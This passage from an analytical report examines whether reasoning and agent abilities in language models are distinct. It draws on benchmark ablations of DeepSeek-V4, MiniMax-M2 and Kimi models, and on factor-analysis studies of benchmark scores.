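| GPQA-Diamond | 82.4 | 72.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.1 | 73.6 |
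| Toolathlon | 35.2 | 46.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.4 | 59.1 |

Suppose a model counts as a reasoner if it scores at least 60% on IMOAnswerBench and as an agent if it scores at least 40% on Toolathlon. V3.2 with thinking is then a reasoner but not an agent, which matches level two. V4-Pro without thinking is an agent but not a reasoner, a combination the ladder excludes. It misses the reasoning threshold by almost 25 points, far more than noise would explain.

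Token limits probably explain part of the pattern. V4-Pro had only 8,000 tokens for each olympiad problem. V3.2 had a 128,000-token window for agent tasks, and DeepSeek found that the model often exceeded it by repeatedly checking its work. V4-Pro is also more than twice as large as V3.2, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking.

Whether V4-Pro's non-thinking mode is an exception to the ladder depends on what the ladder ranks. It is an exception if the ladder ranks systems as people use them. But with thinking switched on, V4-Pro scores 89.8% on IMOAnswerBench and 51.8% on Toolathlon, which makes it both a reasoner and an agent. If the ladder ranks what a developer has built, V4-Pro is therefore an ordinary level-three model, and non-thinking mode is the same model with reduced reasoning.

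### Deleting a model's earlier thoughts

A less drastic test lets the model think before every action but deletes those thoughts afterwards. The Chinese developer MiniMax tried this with its model MiniMax-M2, leaving only the actions and tool results from earlier turns. MiniMax (2025) published these scores:

| Test | Thoughts kept | Thoughts deleted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 87 | 64 | 23 |
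| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (questions for a general assistant with tools) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench (search tasks) | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

Every score fell, but by very different amounts. The drop in software repair was 11 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which could be mostly chance if MiniMax ran each condition once. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* names software engineering and deep search as areas where keeping the thoughts brought particularly large gains, but the published numbers support this only for search.

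One possible reason is that a software project preserves the model's progress. The model can reread the files it has changed and rerun the tests. In a long web search, its thoughts may be the only record of which candidates it has ruled out and why. Without that record, it might investigate the same wrong answer several times.

The largest difference, on τ²-Bench, is also the hardest to interpret. *Open-Weights Coding Leader* gives MiniMax-M2 an overall score of 77.2% on that benchmark, and DeepSeek gives it 76.9%. The score of 87 that MiniMax reports may therefore cover only some of the tasks, or come from a different setup.

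The unfamiliar format could seriously confound this comparison. MiniMax had fine-tuned the model on trajectories that interleaved thoughts with actions and results, so a record without the thoughts would have looked unlike most of what it had learned from. MiniMax could have separated the value of the thoughts from the effect of the unfamiliar format by training a second copy on records without earlier thoughts and comparing the two copies, each in the format it was trained on.

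*Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026), a report from another developer on a model for both audio and text, gives τ²-Bench results for which the model kept only its thoughts from the latest turn. It also reports software repair results with thinking switched off, although the model may take up to 200 turns. How much an agent benefits from keeping its earlier thoughts seems to depend on the model and its training as well as on the task.

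Deleting MiniMax-M2's earlier thoughts removes its memory of its reasoning but not its ability to reason. The model is still a fairly good agent without them, so it stays in the cell for systems with both abilities. The experiment does suggest that long searches use both abilities at once, since a good thought at one step can still be useful dozens of steps later.

### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

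Researchers can remove tools from a reasoning test but not from most agent tests. A model that cannot open or edit files will repair no software, however well it reasons. Evidence on removing tools therefore comes mostly from question-answering benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, which contains thousands of expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. *DeepSeek-V4* reports scores for six models from 2026:

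| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.4 | 54.0 | 17.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 34.7 | 50.4 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0 | 53.1 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8 | 52.0 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.7 | 48.2 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | 51.6 | 7.2 |

Without tools, all six models still solved at least two-thirds as many questions as they did with tools, so they could evidently still reason on their own. Testing without tools is also the fairer way to assess level two, because the human standard for that level excludes tools.

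The order of the models also changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first without tools but fourth with them, while Kimi K2.6 rose from fifth to first. Answering from memory and reasoning seems to be a slightly different skill from finding and using outside information, although the scores with tools are close together.

Tools can raise a score without better reasoning or planning, most obviously when a search finds the answer. Moonshot AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to prevent this. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 44.9% with the site blocked and 51.3% with it open, so leaked answers may have added more than 6 points.

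A test with tools may also allow more thinking. Moonshot AI limited Kimi K2 Thinking to 96,000 tokens of thinking per question without tools. With tools, the model could take 120 steps and think for up to 48,000 tokens per step, so some of the apparent benefit of tools could come from the extra thinking.

DeepSeek's results allow a rough check on whether thinking and tools reinforce each other, because they vary both for its two V4 models.

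| Model and effort | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain from tools (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro, high | 34.5 | 44.7 | 10.2 |
| V4-Pro, maximum | 37.7 | 48.2 | 10.5 |
| V4-Flash, high | 29.4 | 40.3 | 10.9 |
| V4-Flash, maximum | 34.8 | 45.1 | 10.3 |

Tools raised scores by between 10 and 11 points in all four cases, so the benefits of tools and of more thinking roughly added up. Tools should have helped more at maximum effort if more thinking made a model much better at using them, and less if thinking could replace them. However, both effort settings involve a lot of thinking. Testing the non-thinking mode with tools would be more informative, but DeepSeek gives no score for it.

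### Using an ability and acquiring it

A finished model can depend on an ability it learned separately, or work without one that was essential to its training. V4-Pro scores well on agent tasks with thinking turned off. This could be because it learned to act directly from tool tasks, or because it first worked out good actions through long reasoning and then learned to produce them without it.

One of DeepSeek's training experiments gives more direct evidence that reinforcement learning can improve an agent without long reasoning during training or testing. DeepSeek-V3.2 made large gains in tool use from reinforcement learning on artificial agent tasks alone, and the company kept thinking switched off to exclude the effects of long chains of thought.

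This doesn't show that reasoning is dispensable, because the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek's reasoning and agent specialists. A stricter experiment would need a model that had never learned to reason at length. Microsoft's rStar2-Agent was close to such a model before its mathematics training, when it called functions well but solved almost no AIME problems. However, completing Toolathlon's tasks takes much more than calling functions.

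### Where the cases fall among the four profiles

The table places the main cases using competition mathematics as the test of reasoning and OpenAI's one-line definition of an agent.

| System | Reasoner? | Agent? | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | No, it cannot use tools | Reasoner but not agent |
| V4-Pro with thinking, tools removed | Yes | No, it has nothing to act with | Reasoner but not agent |
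| V4-Pro with thinking and tools | Yes | Yes | Both |
| MiniMax-M2 with earlier thoughts deleted | Yes | Yes, but weaker | Both |
| Kimi K2 without extended thinking | Borderline | Yes | Both, or agent but not reasoner |
| V4-Pro without thinking | No | Yes | Agent but not reasoner |

Kimi K2 and V4-Pro without thinking, the two candidates for the excluded cell, each scored higher than R1 on GPQA-Diamond. If R1 counts as a reasoner because of its science score, then both of them must count too, and neither would belong in the excluded cell.

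They would also leave the cell under OpenAI's fuller description of an agent. V4-Pro's agent tests stop after at most 500 steps and don't show that the model could work for several days without thinking. They show that a model can carry out many multi-step tasks with little written reasoning, but they don't yet include the kind of work OpenAI placed on level three.

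## How reasoning and agent scores vary across many models

Some models are strong in reasoning and weak in agent tasks, or the reverse. To find out whether such profiles are typical, researchers compare the scores of dozens of models. Models that do well on reasoning tests usually do well on agent tests too. This correlation is strong, but it's poor evidence that the two abilities have a common cause in training.

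### Reducing a table of scores to a few dimensions

Suppose eight models, numbered by release date, each take a reasoning test and an agent test. Scores on both tests rise steadily from model 1 to model 4. Models 5 to 8 all score much higher than the first four, but each specialises to a different degree.

| Model | Reasoning | Agency | Sum | Reasoning minus agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
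| 2 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 | 70 | 10 |
| 4 | 50 | 40 | 90 | 10 |
| 5 | 60 | 80 | 140 | −20 |
| 6 | 70 | 70 | 140 | 0 |
| 7 | 80 | 60 | 140 | 20 |
| 8 | 90 | 50 | 140 | 40 |

Principal component analysis replaces the test scores with weighted sums of them, called components. The first component captures as much as possible of the variance, a measure of how widely the models' scores differ. The second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Researchers usually rescale the tests first so that all have the same spread. These two already do, so the first component is proportional to the sum of the scores and the second to their difference. The sums have a variance of 1,850 and the differences 250, so the first component explains 1,850/2,100, or 88%, of the variance.

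For two tests with a positive correlation r, the first principal component always explains (1 + r)/2 of the variance, which is 88% here because r is 0.76. Even two unrelated tests would give 50%, but with 40 unrelated tests and many models, each component would explain only about 2.5%. The same percentage can therefore mean very different things in studies with different numbers of tests.

The 88% figure also obscures a change in how reasoning and agency scores are related. Among the first four models, the two rise together perfectly, but among the last four, a model that scores 10 points higher in reasoning scores 10 points lower in agency. The first component still dominates because the older models score so much lower on everything.

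Factor analysis, a closely related method, treats each score as the result of a few hidden factors plus a part specific to that test, and estimates how strongly each test depends on each factor.

### Early studies and the first agent predictions

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, none of which tested agents, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, explained 82% of the variance. The factors were partly correlated, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning. Larger models tended to score higher on all three, so some of this correlation may reflect size.

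*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the scores of 77 base models on eight standard benchmarks. The first principal component of the scores explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. Within each model family, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute.

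They then asked whether simple tests could predict how well a model acts as an agent. For models trained to follow instructions, they computed three component scores, S₁, S₂ and S₃, from tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, and fitted the formula

agent score ≈ σ(b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃ + a),

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the data. They fitted it on weaker models and predicted the strongest ones. The predictions were accurate for GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and for GPT-4 on AgentBoard, two collections of agent tasks. Programming counted heavily in both predictions. School mathematics mattered on AgentBoard, and general knowledge on AgentBench.

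GPT-4 and Claude 2 came out in 2023, before developers began training models at scale to reason with tools. Agent scores already tracked scores on simpler tests then, so joint training can't be what originally linked them. This result comes from only one or two models.

### Epoch AI's general capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which then combined 39 benchmarks into one score. It kept only models with at least eight results and benchmarks created since 2023, including many agent tasks. The first component, which Epoch AI calls "general capability", explained about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and the largest were for tests as different as graduate-level science, code editing and competition mathematics.

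The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant when compared with random data. These were its largest weights:

| Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer desktop | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer desktop | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
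| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical motion from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

The component seemed to reflect skill at agent tasks combined with weakness in vision and mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised this pattern as typical of Anthropic's Claude models. The five models that scored highest on the component were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and o4-mini.

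This seems to separate agents from reasoners statistically, but only roughly. Three of OpenAI's five were versions of GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, so strength in reasoning can't explain their placement. Vision is a more likely explanation. Software repair, the most common agent test in research on joint training, isn't among the component's largest weights. Epoch AI also used each model's best result across its reasoning settings, which hides differences like those between DeepSeek-V4's three thinking modes.

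The second component has to give positive weight to some tests and negative weight to others, because the method requires it to be uncorrelated with the first, which gives positive weight to every test. The minus signs therefore don't show that being a good agent makes a model worse at mathematics. A model with a high "Claudiness" score is worse at mathematics than its general level would suggest, but it may still be better at mathematics than most other models.

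### Larger tables and a different second component

The largest recent study that includes agent tests finds a different second component. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. To find how many dimensions best summarize the scores, they hid some and predicted them from the rest. Two dimensions gave the best predictions. Their final method, which also adjusts for each model's average and each benchmark's difficulty, had a median error of 4.6 points.

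The first component again tracked general capability, with weights of the same sign on all 133 benchmarks. The second had long-context and coding tests on one side, and competition mathematics and agentic web search on the other. In Epoch AI's analysis, mathematics and agent tasks were instead on opposite sides. Several Claude models were again at one extreme, but different tests set them apart.

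The age of the tests might explain part of this second component. One side includes the 2026 editions of two mathematics competitions, while the other includes older coding tests such as MBPP+. *BenchScope* (2026) found a similar effect within a single agent benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, where the second component mainly separated 2024 agents from 2025 agents. It concludes that a component's meaning depends on which models are in the sample. Missing data may also matter, because an algorithm filled in more than three-quarters of the table before Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated their components.

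They also analysed smaller tables with no missing scores, where two components explained more than 90% of the variance. The table with the most benchmarks had 13, but only six models had scores on all of them. Six models can differ in at most five independent ways, however many benchmarks are used, so two components will almost automatically explain a large share of the variance.

Two other studies found that a single dimension explains most of the variance in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found a first component that explains 90% of the variance across 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science.

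| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% by the first component, 97% by three |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those from 2023 onwards | About half by the first component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
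| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by the first component |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, tables without gaps | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | 78–90% by the first component, 91–98% by two |

These percentages don't measure the same thing, because the studies differ in their tests, models and methods. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement about the number of factors to studies that don't meet the method's preconditions, such as the need for tests that cover the full range of relevant abilities. Epoch AI's lower figure may partly reflect its more varied benchmarks, since a few similar tests can make almost any group of models look one-dimensional.

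### Newer and larger models are better at almost everything

Time inflates these correlations, as it did in the invented table. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means both benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The figure was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

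Of these benchmarks, METR's Time Horizons is unusually relevant to level three. It measures the length of tasks an AI agent can complete, based on how long they take a person. It covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models so many years apart would rank the same way on almost any test. Epoch AI says this helps explain why Time Horizons correlates highly with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, even though current models differ on the two.

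Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by fitting a straight line to scores by release date for each of the five tests and keeping only how far each model was above or below the line. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Release dates therefore explain some of the common factor but far from all of it. This correction doesn't remove differences in size between models released at the same time. A large model will usually beat a small one from the same month at both mathematics and software repair, even if the two skills have nothing else in common.

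Krakauer also compared models from different periods, using four of the tests. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived. If training reasoning and tool use together had merged abilities generally, one might expect this share to rise. But the last group contained only four models, and none of the tests measured agency, so the decline is at most a hint that abilities have not merged.

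### Agent tests also require reasoning

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the problem with time because the 14 models it studied, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, came out within about a year of one another. The researchers predicted the models' scores on four agent benchmarks from their answers to questions that involved no agent tasks. For each agent benchmark, they selected the 100 most informative questions from 19 other benchmarks. They left out one model at a time, used the other 13 to choose the questions and fit a formula, and then predicted the missing model's score.

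| Agent benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistant questions) | 5.8 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (software repair with images) | 2.2 | 0.89 |
| SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose software bugs) | 5.1 | 0.89 |

The predictions also identified the better of two models about 84% of the time. Agent scores are thus fairly predictable from ordinary questions, even among recent models. Predictions for SWE-bench Verified had small errors but ranked the models least accurately, presumably because the models' scores were close together. That ranking also depended on resampling the agent tasks to reduce noise, and its correlation was only 0.39 without this step.

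Such correlations arise partly because agent tests contain reasoning problems. According to Song and colleagues, all four agent benchmarks require reasoning, planning, writing code and recovering from errors. A model that can't work out why a program fails will repair little software, however well it uses the tools. This overlap supports Altman's claim that agents depend on reasoning. But it also means that a correlation between the two kinds of test doesn't show that reasoning is linked to the skills specific to acting, such as keeping track of a long task.

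A question can also predict agent scores without testing a skill that agents use. The best predictors of ordinary software repair came largely from visual puzzles and retrieval tasks, although the repairs involve no images. Song and colleagues explain that most of the 14 models already handled the coding questions, so those did little to separate them. The visual questions separated the models more clearly, perhaps partly because some, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, work only with text. If so, the visual questions would predict repair scores by indicating which models come from certain companies.

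### Deep and contingent explanations

A general factor would also appear if companies worked on every ability at once, even if training one ability did not improve the others. An AI company with more chips, data and staff can train separately for mathematics and software repair and get higher scores on both.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and raising it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for that work because customers want all of the abilities.

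Epoch AI considers "Claudiness" a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training environments may be stronger evidence, since they would need these environments less if improvement at one task carried over freely to others. But they might buy them even if skills carried over well. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for and checking whether scores on it still track general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what is in the training data.

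The controlled experiments fit the contingent explanation better, at least for simple tool use. When Wu and colleagues trained copies of a model on mathematics alone, function calling barely changed. Released models can still be good at both because their developers train them on both.

Training choices can also make models score differently on tests that depend on much the same ability. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports an experiment where models practised each kind of task by reinforcement learning before the test. Two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, ranked the models quite differently without this practice but much more similarly with it. Some of the original disagreement evidently came from how familiar each model was with the type of question. If the same is true of agent tasks, a component like "Claudiness" could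 partly measure practice. Nobody has yet shown this by giving reasoning models and agent models equal practice at both reasoning and agent tasks.

### Consequences for a ladder

A strong common factor is compatible with OpenAI's order, because a single ability can produce both rungs if the agent threshold requires more of it. One could also drop the named rungs and rank models by general capability alone, which is roughly what the Epoch Capabilities Index does. It now combines 41 benchmarks, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it in November. The index is useful for tracking overall progress, but it can't show whether a model is better at reasoning or at acting. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the index's method, acknowledges that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities.

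A dominant factor also doesn't guarantee that every model will follow the order. Suppose the threshold is 70 on both tests in the invented table. Model 5 scores 60 for reasoning and 80 for agency, so it would count as an agent but not a reasoner, even though one component explains 88% of the variance.
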